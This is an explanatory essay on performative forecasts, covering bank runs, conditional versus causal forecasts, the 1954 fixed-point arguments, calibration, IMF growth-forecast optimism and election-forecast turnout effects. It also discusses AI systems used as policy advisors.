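# Policy forecasts that change the behavior they predict, and what this means for AI advisors

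## What does it mean for a forecast to change what it predicts?

A performative forecast is one that affects the outcome it predicts. Weather forecasts are the usual example of forecasts that don't. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry and the University of Chicago's Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative sent 38 million farmers an AI forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* says the forecast helped farmers decide when to plant, whether to buy more seed and whether to switch crops. The farmers changed their plans, but this had no effect on when the rain came. A forecast that a bank will fail, or that an epidemic will fill the hospitals by March, is different because the behavior of the people who hear it decides the outcome. Depositors take out their money, and people who fear infection stay at home.

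A forecast can change one outcome without affecting another. If the ministry had also forecast the size of the rice harvest, the farmers' new planting decisions could have made that second forecast wrong. So it makes little sense to ask whether a forecast is performative without saying which outcome you mean.

### Two routes from forecast to outcome

On the first route, people hear the forecast and react to it. In June 2008 the US senator Charles Schumer wrote to bank regulators about IndyMac, a large mortgage lender. KPBS (2008) reported his warning that heavy withdrawals could leave the bank in a "disastrous financial situation". The letter became public, and over the next 11 business days depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion. The Office of Thrift Supervision (2008), the federal regulator that closed the bank, called this run the immediate cause of the closing.

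The second route is through policy. Someone in authority acts on the forecast, and people adapt to the action, often without having seen the forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a hospital that uses a model to predict which patients will soon be readmitted, and gives extra follow-up care to those at high risk. The care prevents some of the readmissions the model predicted. Patients who learn how the hospital allocates the care also have a reason to exaggerate their symptoms in the discharge interview, and the model then receives worse data than it was trained on.

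Both routes can operate at once. Suppose a health ministry publishes a forecast of next month's hospital admissions and closes bars because of it. Some people see the forecast and stay at home, while others meet in private houses because the bars are shut. The first reaction lowers admissions and the second offsets part of the closure's effect, but nobody can tell from the month's total how much each contributed.

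Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount that the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani separated private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which can alter the course of events. This distinction is less clear for a government. Keeping a forecast inside the ministry prevents the public from reacting to it, but officials can still change the outcome by acting on it.

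### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The sociologist Robert K. Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with a story about an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is solvent, but a rumor spreads that it is not, depositors line up to withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals ruin it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) breaks the process into steps. One depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws money, which makes a second depositor more likely to believe the same and withdraw too, and so on until the bank fails. In a footnote, Merton also named the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes behavior in a way that makes the prophecy fail. It is now more often called a self-defeating forecast, and the typical case is a warning that people heed. Traffic forecasts can also be self-defeating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner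 point out that if a navigation service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and it fills up.

Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the start, a condition sociologists have disputed. It is sometimes hard to say what was true before anyone acted. Biggs gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd because they believe it is violent, after which the crowd fights back. Biggs asks whether the crowd would have gone home if the police had believed otherwise and held back, rather than whether it was peaceable to begin with. If it would have, the belief fulfilled itself, whatever the crowd was "really" like. Biggs also requires that at least some of those involved mistake the belief for a mere reflection of the facts. But a forecaster can create the same effect while fully understanding it, so a broader definition is more useful here, in which a self-fulfilling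 forecast is any forecast that makes itself come true.

IndyMac shows how hard it can be to establish what would have happened without a forecast. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal regulators seize crippled IndyMac Bank* reports that the regulator's director, John Reich, said the run had finally brought the bank down, but conceded that it was already in distress. The New York Sun's *Office of Thrift Supervision Shuts Down IndyMac* reports that Schumer blamed the bank's own lending and the regulator's failure to stop it. Both men had an interest in the answer. A later review by the US Treasury's inspector general lists the impact of Schumer's letter among the causes of failure, along with a high-risk business strategy, a lack of core deposits, inadequate loss reserves and unsound underwriting. The letter very probably changed when IndyMac failed. It is much less certain that the bank would have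 survived without it, and to that extent the letter is a better example of a performative forecast than of a self-fulfilling one.

When a forecast changes the outcome, the forecaster's track record becomes hard to interpret. Merton wrote that a self-fulfilling prophecy "perpetuates a reign of error", because the prophet can point to the outcome as proof. In a medical example from Fybish and Susnjak, a model predicts that a patient will die, the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies, so the prediction counts as correct. The readmission model has the reverse problem, because its prediction counts as a false alarm when the follow-up care works. Someone who compared the two models on accuracy alone could therefore prefer the one that did harm.

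Many performative forecasts fall between fully self-fulfilling and fully self-defeating. For example, a forecast of 10,000 infections may frighten people enough to bring the number down to 8,000, in which case the forecast has a real effect but is moderately wrong.

### Policy actions and policy rules

A policy action is a single decision, such as closing one city's schools for two weeks. A policy rule is the systematic way a government reacts to circumstances, such as closing schools in any city where forecast hospital admissions pass a threshold. The government need not write the rule down, because parents will notice if ministers have closed schools at about the same point in each of the last four outbreaks.

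The same closure can have different effects in the two cases. A surprise closure catches parents without childcare, and many of them stay at home. Under a familiar rule, parents watch the admissions figures, arrange for grandparents to help and go to work as usual, so children mix with their grandparents instead of their classmates. Data from the surprise closures would therefore be a poor guide to the effects of the rule. The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is the broader claim that relationships economists estimate under one policy rule will generally change when the rule changes.

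The difference between a single action and a rule also matters for forecasters. An official who consults a forecast once, before an unusual decision, is using it for a single action. But when officials consult the same model before every decision and usually follow it, the model becomes part of their decision rule, and people can start to anticipate its recommendations.

### Unconditional, conditional and causal forecasts

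Forecasts also differ in how they treat the policy itself. An unconditional forecast gives one expectation for the outcome and leaves the policy unstated. A conditional forecast is a set of forecasts, one for each value of some other variable, such as each policy option. A causal forecast concerns what would happen if someone imposed an option, rather than what happens in the cases where officials happen to choose it. If $Y$ is the outcome and $A$ the policy, statisticians write the three as

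$$E[Y], \qquad E[Y \mid A=a], \qquad E[Y \mid do(A=a)],$$

where $E$ stands for the expected value and "do" marks that someone sets the policy from outside.

People easily confuse the last two, and an invented example shows the harm this can do. Imagine 100 outbreaks of a disease, half severe and half mild. With schools open, a severe outbreak leads to 1,000 hospital admissions and a mild one to 200. Closing the schools cuts either figure by 30 percent, to 700 or 140. Ministers can usually tell which kind of outbreak they face, and they close schools in 45 of the 50 severe outbreaks and 5 of the 50 mild ones. The unconditional forecast for a new outbreak is then 462 admissions. The other two kinds of forecast are as follows.

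| Average admissions per outbreak | Schools closed | Schools open |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecast | 644 | 280 |
| Causal forecast | 420 | 600 |

Both rows are correct. Outbreaks with closed schools have more than twice as many admissions as those with open schools because ministers close schools when an outbreak is bad. But a minister who reads the conditional row as advice will keep schools open. If every minister does this, the average with open schools will rise from 280 to 600, so the conditional forecast is accurate only as long as nobody uses it to decide whether to close schools.

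Decision-makers usually need causal forecasts, which are harder to make. Nobody can observe the same outbreak with schools both open and closed, so the forecaster needs an experiment or some assumption about how ministers have decided whether to close schools. Causal forecasts can also be performative. A forecast of a closure's effects has to include how parents respond to the closure and, if the forecast is public, to the forecast itself.

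People can also react to a forecast even when it is conditional. Senator Schumer wrote in his letter that IndyMac could fail if regulators did not act quickly. Depositors, who had no way to make the regulators act, could still withdraw their money.

### AI systems as policy advisors

An AI policy advisor is an AI system whose forecasts or recommendations people use to make public policy. The term covers both specialized statistical models and systems that answer questions in ordinary language. In *AI is changing the policy cycle. Are policymakers ready?*, van de Laar places forecasting and simulation, which model the likely outcomes of each policy option, at the stage where officials choose between options. The difference between a conditional and a causal forecast matters most at that stage.

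Since the end of 2022, European Central Bank staff have used a machine-learning model as one of their tools for preparing monetary policy. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which uses some 60 economic variables to produce a range of likely inflation rates. In two quarters of 2025, that range lay mostly or entirely above the bank's own projection, and inflation was 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. The model forecasts only a few months ahead, and interest rates generally take longer than that to have most of their effect on prices, so the bank was unlikely to make a forecast wrong by acting on it. A two-year forecast would leave time for that effect. If the bank raised rates in response to a forecast of high inflation and inflation then stayed low, the model would look mistaken, even if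 the higher rates had kept inflation down.

Hospitals in England offer a second case. According to *Faster treatments and support for health workers*, which the UK government published in December 2025, 50 health service organizations use an AI tool that forecasts how many people will need emergency care on a given day, and managers use the forecast to plan staff and beds. Extra nurses on a Friday do not change how many people break a wrist that day, so the forecast of arrivals has almost as little effect on what it predicts as a weather forecast does. A forecast of waiting times from the same data would affect what it predicts, because managers would add staff to prevent the predicted waits.

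Other tools supply evidence rather than numbers. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes an AI tool from Nesta, a British innovation charity, that finds and summarizes what other countries have tried. Forty people at the UK's health department and 10 at the Cabinet Office have tested it, many of them on live policy questions. An official who reads that a policy worked abroad and expects it to work at home is making a causal forecast, even if the tool doesn't provide one.

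### One advisor, many listeners

Neither route requires AI, only that someone believes the forecast and acts on it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would disturb the economy it described. In the IndyMac case, the forecast came from a senator's letter.

AI can change how many people act on the same forecast at the same time. Human advisors disagree, and their clients do different things, so some of the reactions cancel out. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reported a plan for a single National Artificial Intelligence System to advise the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates, its Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies from January 2026. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence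 System* now describes the system as an advisory member of these boards. A seat on a board is weaker evidence of influence than the European Central Bank's account of a model at work, but the arrangement shows how many decision-makers could act on one system's forecast at once.

Suppose twenty government companies each ask such a system whether to borrow this year or next, and it forecasts that borrowing will be cheaper next year. If only one company waits, the cost of borrowing doesn't change, but if all twenty wait, they crowd into next year's market and push the cost up, much as the drivers filled the quiet road. A shared advisor could in principle do better than twenty separate consultants, because it could consider all its clients at once and spread their borrowing over the two years. To do that, it would need a good estimate of its own influence, and it would in effect be deciding which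 company borrows when.

When advisors disagree, some companies borrow now and others wait, so an analyst can compare the results to estimate what would have happened if a company had chosen differently. That estimate is hard to make when every company follows the same advice, because none of them made the other choice.

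## Can a forecast come true after people react to it?

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast can't come true after people react to it. He had studied the business forecasters of the day during a stay at Harvard, and he published his conclusions as *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"). Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, summarizes his three objections. Economic data were too few and too mixed for statistical methods, and the processes behind the business cycle were too irregular to yield exact laws. Better statistics might have answered those two objections, but not the third, which was that consumers who hear a forecast anticipate what it predicts, and their reactions make it false.

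Morgenstern thought that any forecast accepted by enough people "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman 2014, *Fortune Tellers*). He illustrated this with the chase between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. Holmes is on a train to Dover and can get off early, at Canterbury. If Moriarty expects him in Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work this out and wait there, so Holmes should go on to Dover, and so on without end. Morgenstern believed the problem got worse with more than two people, as in a real economy.

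A forecaster seems to face the same regress. People react to the forecast and make it false, so the forecaster adjusts it to allow for their reaction, and then people react to the adjusted forecast.

### The replies of 1954

In two 1954 papers, economists avoided the regress by asking whether a forecast can equal the outcome it causes. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers respond to price forecasts. Herbert Simon studied election polls, which can draw voters toward the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or toward the one behind (an underdog effect). All three concluded that a correct public forecast is possible in principle if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast.

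When the forecast is a single probability, the proof takes a few lines. Let $p$ be the announced probability of some event and $R(p)$ the probability that results once people have reacted. $R$ is the response function, and a forecast is self-consistent if $R(p) = p$. Suppose $R$ is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Now take the difference between outcome and forecast,

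$$g(p) = R(p) - p.$$

At $p = 0$, the difference $g(p)$ is $R(0)$, which can't be negative because it is a probability. At $p = 1$, it is $R(1) - 1$, which can't be positive. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that is at or above zero at $p = 0$ and at or below zero at $p = 1$ must equal zero for some $p$ from 0 to 1. The forecast is self-consistent wherever $g(p) = 0$.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a square that has forecasts along the bottom, outcomes up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. Any line drawn across the square from the left edge to the right without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal, so at least one forecast equals its outcome. For several quantities, such as the prices of ten goods, the same conclusion follows from a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

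Morgenstern's claim was therefore too strong, because a forecast can remain correct even if people react to it violently. Grunberg and Modigliani went further and concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events are those of private prediction. This means a forecaster who could make a correct prediction in secret could, in principle, also make one in public.

### Forecasts that people counteract or reinforce

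Let $q$ be the announced chance that hospitals overflow this winter, and suppose that people's caution brings the actual chance to

$$R(q) = 0.8 - 0.6q.$$

If the ministry announces no risk at all, nobody takes care and the chance is 0.8. A forecaster who ignores reactions would therefore announce 0.8, which frightens people enough to bring the chance down to 0.32. But announcing 0.32 makes people careless again, and the chance rises to 0.61. If the forecaster keeps announcing whatever chance the last forecast produced, the forecasts run 0.8, 0.32, 0.61, 0.44, 0.54 and settle on 0.5, because announcing 0.5 produces a chance of 0.5.

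The series settles because each correction shrinks the error. Rearranging the formula gives

$$R(q) - 0.5 = -0.6\,(q - 0.5),$$

so a forecast that is too high by some amount leads to one that is too low by 60 percent of that amount. After ten corrections, the initial gap of 0.3 is down to about 0.002.

With a stronger reaction this stops working. If the response function is $1 - q$, the forecaster who starts at 0.8 goes to 0.2, back to 0.8, and so on forever. A curve that falls even more steeply where it crosses the diagonal sends the corrections outward. For example, take

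$$R(q) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{8(q - 0.5)}},$$

which has a slope of $-2$ at the crossing. A forecaster who starts at 0.55, very close to the right answer, goes on to 0.40, 0.69, 0.18, 0.93 and 0.03, and ends up swinging between about 2 and 98 percent. The general rule is that corrections settle when the slope at the crossing is between $-1$ and 1, as long as the forecaster starts near enough to it.

In all of these cases, 0.5 is a correct forecast, whether or not the corrections reach it. The philosopher Roger Buck thought the 1954 theorem depended on a converging series of corrections, which Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called a tempting mistake. A forecaster who knows the response function can solve $R(q) = q$ directly and publish once. A forecaster who doesn't know it may have to correct by trial and error, much as engineers retrain a predictive model on data that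 its own use has changed. Whether those corrections converge depends heavily on the slope. Smaller steps can help. If the forecaster facing the steep curve above moves only halfway toward each new result, the forecasts settle on 0.5.

Some forecasts feed themselves instead. Suppose the announced chance that a bank will fail is $q$ and the actual chance is

$$R(q) = 0.2 + 0.5q,$$

because the announcement leads some depositors to withdraw their money. The self-consistent forecast is 0.4. A forecaster who starts at 0.8 gets 0.6, then 0.5, then 0.45, approaching 0.4 from above as the error halves each time.

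In both examples, accuracy is a weak reason to choose a forecast. If the forecaster announced that the bank was perfectly safe, the chance of failure would be 0.2, so the accurate forecast doubles the risk. In the hospital example, the exaggerated forecast of 0.8 leaves a 32 percent chance of overflow, compared with 50 percent under the accurate forecast, so it does more for public health. A ministry that cared only about hospitals would be tempted to exaggerate, at least until people learned to discount its forecasts.

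### When no correct forecast exists

The proof fails if the response function jumps, and governments can easily cause a jump. Suppose hospitals will overflow with probability 0.9 if the government does nothing. The government has a measure that is certain to prevent this, and uses it exactly when the announced chance exceeds one half. Then

$$R(p) = \begin{cases} 0.9 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } p > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

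Any announcement above one half triggers the measure, and the true chance drops to zero. Any announcement of one half or less leaves it at 0.9. No number is correct, however much the forecaster knows about the disease, the hospitals and the government. Here Morgenstern was right. (The forecaster could escape by publishing two conditional forecasts, 0.9 without the measure and zero with it.)

Real governments are less mechanical than this, so the theorem seems to apply after all. Suppose the probability that ministers act rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the announced chance goes from 0.45 to 0.55. The response function is then continuous, and a self-consistent forecast exists at 0.495, where ministers act with a probability of 45 percent. But this forecast is not much easier to find, because the curve has a slope of $-9$ there. If a forecaster announced 0.48 instead, the true chance would be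 0.63.

A related objection is that each of Simon's voters picks one candidate or the other, so the vote share can only move in steps. John Barrow, who wrote a book on impossibility, argued in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". The mathematical point is fair, but its importance depends on the size of the steps. If a million voters each change their minds at a slightly different poll figure, the vote share never jumps by more than one millionth, and some forecast will be correct to within one millionth, which is close enough for practical purposes. The objection becomes serious when many people switch at the same point, or when one powerful person does, as in the threshold case.

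Correct forecasts can also fail to exist for less obvious reasons. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy whose members trade under uncertainty. Jordan found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. This restriction is awkward because forecasters generally want to use all the data they can get.

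### What the forecaster has to know

Even where a self-consistent forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation in the model, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the hospital example, suppose the public reacts only half as strongly as the forecaster assumed, making the true response function $0.8 - 0.3q$. The forecaster announces 0.5 and the chance turns out to be 0.65. The correct announcement would have been about 0.62, but the forecaster could not have worked that out from the epidemiology alone.

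Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion about private prediction therefore looks too optimistic. To forecast correctly in secret, an epidemiologist needs to know how people behave when they have heard nothing, but a correct public forecast also requires knowing how they would behave after each announcement, including ones nobody has ever made.

There may also be several correct forecasts. Imagine a bank whose depositors pay close attention to one another, with the response function

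$$R(q) = 3q^2 - 2q^3.$$

This curve crosses the diagonal three times, so the forecaster can correctly announce that the bank will certainly survive, that it will certainly fail, or that its chances are even. The even forecast is unstable. Announcing a 0.6 chance of failure makes the actual chance 0.65, announcing 0.65 raises it to 0.72, and further corrections lead toward certain failure. Starting at 0.4, corrections lead toward certain survival. Accuracy gives the forecaster no reason to choose between forecasting certain survival and certain failure, although the depositors would strongly prefer survival.

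Palacio-Vera argues that in some settings the forecaster can manage with much less knowledge. The argument rests on a model with two main types of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers choosing between two roads. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run. After each round, people compare the share $Y_t$ who actually chose one of the options with the share $Z_t$ they had expected, and they revise their expectation by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error:

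$$Z_{t+1} = Z_t + \alpha\,(Y_t - Z_t).$$

If everyone is a hermit and corrects the whole error ($\alpha = 1$), traffic swings back and forth between the two roads forever. If they correct only part of it, traffic settles into a division that depends on the drivers' own preferences, not on any forecast. A forecaster who announces that division will eventually be right, even if many drivers don't believe the announcement. This remains true if some drivers are trackers. With equal numbers of hermits and trackers, the two reactions cancel out and traffic settles after one round.

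A population made up entirely of trackers has no such resting point. Any level of withdrawals can sustain itself, so any forecast that everyone believes comes true. If people only partly believe the forecast, it fails, but a forecaster who knows how much they believe it can still privately predict the result. In Palacio-Vera's example, a forecaster publicly predicts a share of 7/8 but correctly expects 7/16, knowing that the actual share will be half the announced one.

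The distinction identifies the forecaster's main concern, which is working out where traffic will settle in the case of drivers and being believed in the case of depositors. The favorable result for hermits is limited, because the forecast comes true only once the system has settled, and a ministry usually wants to know about next month. Palacio-Vera adds that the resting point must be unique and that people must reach it before it moves. The model also leaves out threshold effects, a serious omission for banks, which fail when withdrawals exceed the cash they can raise.

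### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) answers the 1928 question without assuming that people's response to a forecast is continuous or that the forecaster knows what it will be. The paper's standard is calibration, which means that events given a 30 percent chance happen 30 percent of the time, and likewise for every other figure. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always come close to this with a reasonable amount of data and computing time, however people react. A stronger version also requires calibration within many different groups of people.

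The method requires repeated forecasts. Before each one, an algorithm adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast) for every probability it could announce, giving more weight to cases like the present one and to forecasts close to that probability. If the total is positive, events have happened more often than forecasts near that probability implied, so the algorithm tries a higher probability. If the total is negative, it tries a lower one. It announces the probability at which the total is zero, or announces 0 or 1 if there is no such probability. Like the 1954 crossing argument, this requires a continuous curve, but the curve is now the algorithm's own total, which its designer controls, instead of the public's reaction. After $n$ rounds the forecaster has $n$ prediction rules and picks one at random for each new case. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$,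 so four times as much data halves it.

Perdomo mentions schools where counselors give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cutoff. The older theorem fails when people's response jumps at a cutoff like this, but the newer result can still apply because the forecaster has many students to learn from. It helps much less with a single forecast of whether a new virus will overwhelm the hospitals this winter, because the forecaster needs many rounds in which people respond in the same way.

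Choosing at random matters most when no single forecast is correct. Game theory, which Morgenstern later founded with John von Neumann, resolves the chase between Holmes and Moriarty in a similar way, by having each man choose his station at random. In the threshold case above, the forecaster could announce 0.5 five times out of nine and 0.501 the other four. The government does nothing after a forecast of 0.5 and acts after 0.501, so the hospitals overflow nine times out of ten after the first forecast and never after the second. The average chance of overflow is $0.9 \times 5/9 = 0.5$, as announced, but the forecasts count as calibrated only if we treat 0.5 and 0.501 as the same forecast, which the government does not.

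Perdomo shows how little such forecasts can be worth with an even simpler response function,

$$R(p) = \begin{cases} p + 0.01 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ p - 0.01 & \text{if } p > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

The outcome always differs from the forecast by one percentage point, so again no single number is correct. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is calibrated in the same approximate sense. But the forecast is always about 50 percent, the event happens about half the time, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. If the event counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the average squared error is about 0.25, and no fixed forecast has a larger error.

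A forecaster who always announced 0 would be slightly miscalibrated, since the event would still happen 1 percent of the time, but the average squared error would fall to 0.01. Always announcing 1 would give the same error, because the event would then happen 99 percent of the time. If the event is a hospital overflow, the two forecasters would get the same score even though the first almost eliminated overflows and the second made them almost certain.

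## How strongly do published forecasts move events?

How easily a forecaster can find a self-consistent forecast depends on how strongly people react to forecasts, which is hard to measure. A company that makes predictions about individual customers can run experiments on them, but nobody can give half an economy a different growth forecast. Comparing past forecasts with outcomes doesn't help much either, because the two usually share causes. If a central bank forecasts a recession and one follows, the forecast may have frightened companies into cutting investment, or the bank's economists may have noticed falling orders that would have led to a recession anyway.

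A small model shows how misleading the comparison can be. Let $X$ stand for the economic conditions that forecasters can see, and let the forecast be $F = X + e$, where $e$ is a quirk of the forecaster, such as a cheerful temperament, that has nothing to do with conditions. The outcome is $Y = X + bF$ plus some luck, and $b$ is the effect of the forecast. An analyst who plots many outcomes against many forecasts and draws the best line through them will find a slope of about

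$$b + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(e)},$$

where Var (the variance) measures how much a quantity varies. The fraction is there even if nobody reads the forecast. It is closest to 1 for the best forecasters, whose quirks are small, so an excellent forecast that sits unread in a drawer will seem to move the economy one for one. To isolate $b$, the analyst needs variation in $e$ alone, for example because chance decided whether an optimist or a pessimist made the forecast.

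### Growth forecasts and IMF mission chiefs

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes growth forecasts for all its member countries. A "mission chief" leads the team that prepares each country's forecast, and the IMF moves its chiefs to new countries every few years. Beaudry and Willems (2022), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, treat these moves as a natural experiment. If some chiefs are habitually optimistic, and the IMF doesn't send them disproportionately to countries heading for trouble, an optimist's arrival raises a country's forecast for reasons unrelated to its prospects.

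In the working-paper version, Beaudry and Willems (2018) identified 705 chiefs, 475 of whom had led teams for more than one country. For each country, they estimated a chief's optimism from the gap between forecast and actual growth in the chief's other postings. If a chief had covered Albania, Rwanda and Thailand, the optimism score for Rwanda came from Albania and Thailand alone. Chiefs who were too optimistic elsewhere tended to be too optimistic in Rwanda as well.

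Leaving out the country's own record solves a second problem. A forecast error is the forecast minus actual growth, so the error rises when growth collapses for any reason. Large overestimates would therefore go with slumps even if nobody read the forecasts. But a slump in Rwanda can't affect a score based on the records of Albania and Thailand.

Overestimating average annual growth by one percentage point lowers growth three years later by about one point, according to *The downside of great expectations* (2022), the American Economic Association's summary of the published result. In the working paper, the estimates of this effect ranged from 1.1 to 1.7 points, and a one-point overestimate also raised the chance of a recession three years later, which averages 25 percent, by about 8 percentage points.

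A single chief's temperament rarely produces an error that large. By the working paper's figures, a chief one standard deviation more optimistic than average adds about a quarter of a point to the three-year forecast error. That would lower growth in the third year by roughly a third of a point, which is still a large loss to come from the choice of one chief.

The damage seems to come through debt. After a more optimistic forecast, private borrowing rises quickly, and public debt climbs faster from the second year on. Investment falls as a share of national income, which suggests that people are spending the expected income before they have it. Growth is higher for about two years and lower from the fourth, so the same forecast can look self-fulfilling at first and self-defeating later. This evidence is weaker than the main result because it uses the whole forecast, including any justified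 optimism, and a forecaster who correctly predicts a good year does not cause it. But as Beaudry and Willems point out, justified optimism should make later growth look better, so it can't easily explain the later slowdown.

They found no such effect when they looked only at advanced economies. Banks, rating agencies and many others publish forecasts for those countries, so an optimistic mission chief has less influence there. Pessimism also seems to have a weaker effect than optimism. According to the American Economic Association, Willems and a colleague later found that overly cautious forecasts do a little good, but much less than the harm done by overly optimistic ones.

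### Does the IMF assign its chiefs at random?

The IMF does not assign chiefs to countries strictly at random. Beaudry and Willems acknowledge that more experienced chiefs tend to cover high-profile countries with IMF loans, and that some chiefs ask for lighter postings for family reasons. But the experiment requires only that a chief's optimism be unrelated to the country's prospects. To match optimists with countries in danger, IMF managers would have to know how optimistic each chief is and which countries are about to have a recession, and IMF forecasts predicted only 24 percent of recessions a year ahead.

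Later research gives this assumption some indirect support. Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis (2024), in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, studied 835 mission chiefs and found that a country's economic and political conditions do not predict the biases of its next chief. However, they measured bias in the conditions that chiefs attach to loans, and a chief who is strict about loans can still be optimistic about growth.

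Clark, Dolan and Hanson (2025), in *Individuals in Institutions*, studied resident representatives, who live in the countries they cover, and found that the IMF tends to send those with elite economics degrees, or with passports from the five largest shareholder countries, to richer countries. If the IMF assigns mission chiefs the same way, and people with these backgrounds are unusually optimistic or pessimistic, then a mission chief's optimism would be related to the country's wealth. This is probably not a serious problem, because Beaudry and Willems in effect compare each country with itself over time, which removes lasting differences in wealth between countries.

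It is harder to be sure that chiefs affect growth only through their forecasts. Lang and colleagues found that a chief whose record is one standard deviation stricter than average attaches about 6 percent more conditions to a loan. An optimistic chief might therefore negotiate a different loan program, which could itself affect growth. The absence of an effect in advanced economies doesn't rule this out, because those countries seldom have IMF loan programs that could affect their growth.

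The estimate probably also understates the harm. An optimistic chief usually stays for several years, so a new rosy forecast may be stimulating the economy just as the debts from the first one begin to hurt. Beaudry and Willems (2020) show in their online appendix that this overlap would push the estimate toward zero. Overall, the evidence that optimistic forecasts damage some economies is good, but the one-for-one figure is much less certain.

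### Win probabilities and turnout

Before the 2016 US presidential election, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70 to 99 percent chance of winning. After she lost, some people suspected the forecasts had kept her supporters at home. A win probability can make a race look much less close than the polls do. For example, a candidate expected to get 52 percent of the vote, with a standard error of 2 points, has about an 84 percent chance of winning.

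*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports two experiments on the effect of election forecasts. In the first, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race in which they agreed with one of the candidates. Some saw that candidate's projected vote share, others the equivalent chance of winning, and others both. The results at the upper end of the range were as follows:

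| Forecast shown | Average vote share expected | Average chance of winning reported |
|---|---|---|
| 55 percent of the vote | 56.5 percent | 59.6 percent |
| 87 percent chance of winning | 64.6 percent | 69.9 percent |

People who saw the win probability expected a landslide, but they estimated the candidate's chances more accurately than people who saw the vote share. Which format misled people more therefore depends on whether they were asked about the vote share or the chance of winning. Across the whole experiment, 38 percent of respondents gave the same number for both.

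In Westwood and colleagues' first experiment, a survey, about 93 percent of people said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. The researchers argue that this is weak evidence against an effect, because people can tell a survey they will vote without giving anything up. In their second experiment, they gave 1,171 people $15 each and put them in teams for five rounds of a game. A vote cost $1 and raised the team's chance of winning, and each player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before each decision, players saw a forecast that was supposedly based on a poll of the players but was actually random. Voting was 3.4 percentage points lower when the forecast gave one side a 70 percent chance than when it gave even odds, and 6.9 points lower at 90 percent. The projected vote share had no detectable effect.

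This game was very different from a real election. Winning instead of losing was worth $4 to a player, so anyone who only wanted to make money should have voted only if their chance of casting the deciding vote was above 25 percent. The chance is almost never that high in a large group, so abstaining was usually the profitable choice whatever the forecast. In a real election, people also vote out of duty or concern for the country, and those motives remain when the race looks safe. However, Westwood and colleagues found that telling players the group was larger or smaller made no difference, which suggests that players relied on a rough sense of whether the race was open.

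The statistician Andrew Gelman, who has built election forecasts, doubts that forecasts depress turnout much. In the discussion of *About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021), Gelman recalls the 1980 election, when television networks declared Ronald Reagan the winner before polls had closed in the West. People blamed the announcement for the Democrats' poor results there. If that explanation and the similar one for 2016 are both right, Democrats stayed home in 1980 because they expected to lose and in 2016 because they expected to win. Gelman suspects that the analysts who offer these explanations, who are mostly Democrats, treat Republican turnout as fixed and think only Democratic turnout can change.

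The 1980 example is less damaging than it seems, because there was no sign in the game that the effect differed between the side that was ahead and the side that was behind. Still, the objection shows that a fall in turnout need not favor either party. Westwood and colleagues' argument that forecasts hurt Clinton therefore depends on Democrats having paid more attention to the forecasts. They point out that every site they examined that published win probabilities had a left-leaning audience. This is reasonable evidence about who saw the forecasts, but it doesn't show who stayed at home.

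Field experiments on polls give more reason for doubt. In the 2010 elections for state governor, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017, *One in a Million*) showed some voters a poll with a narrow gap between the candidates and others a poll with a wide gap. The polls changed what people believed about the race, but official voting records showed no effect on turnout. In 2014 the researchers mailed similar polls to about 80,000 households. They again found no significant effect, and could rule out the close poll raising turnout by more than 0.8 percentage points relative to the other poll.

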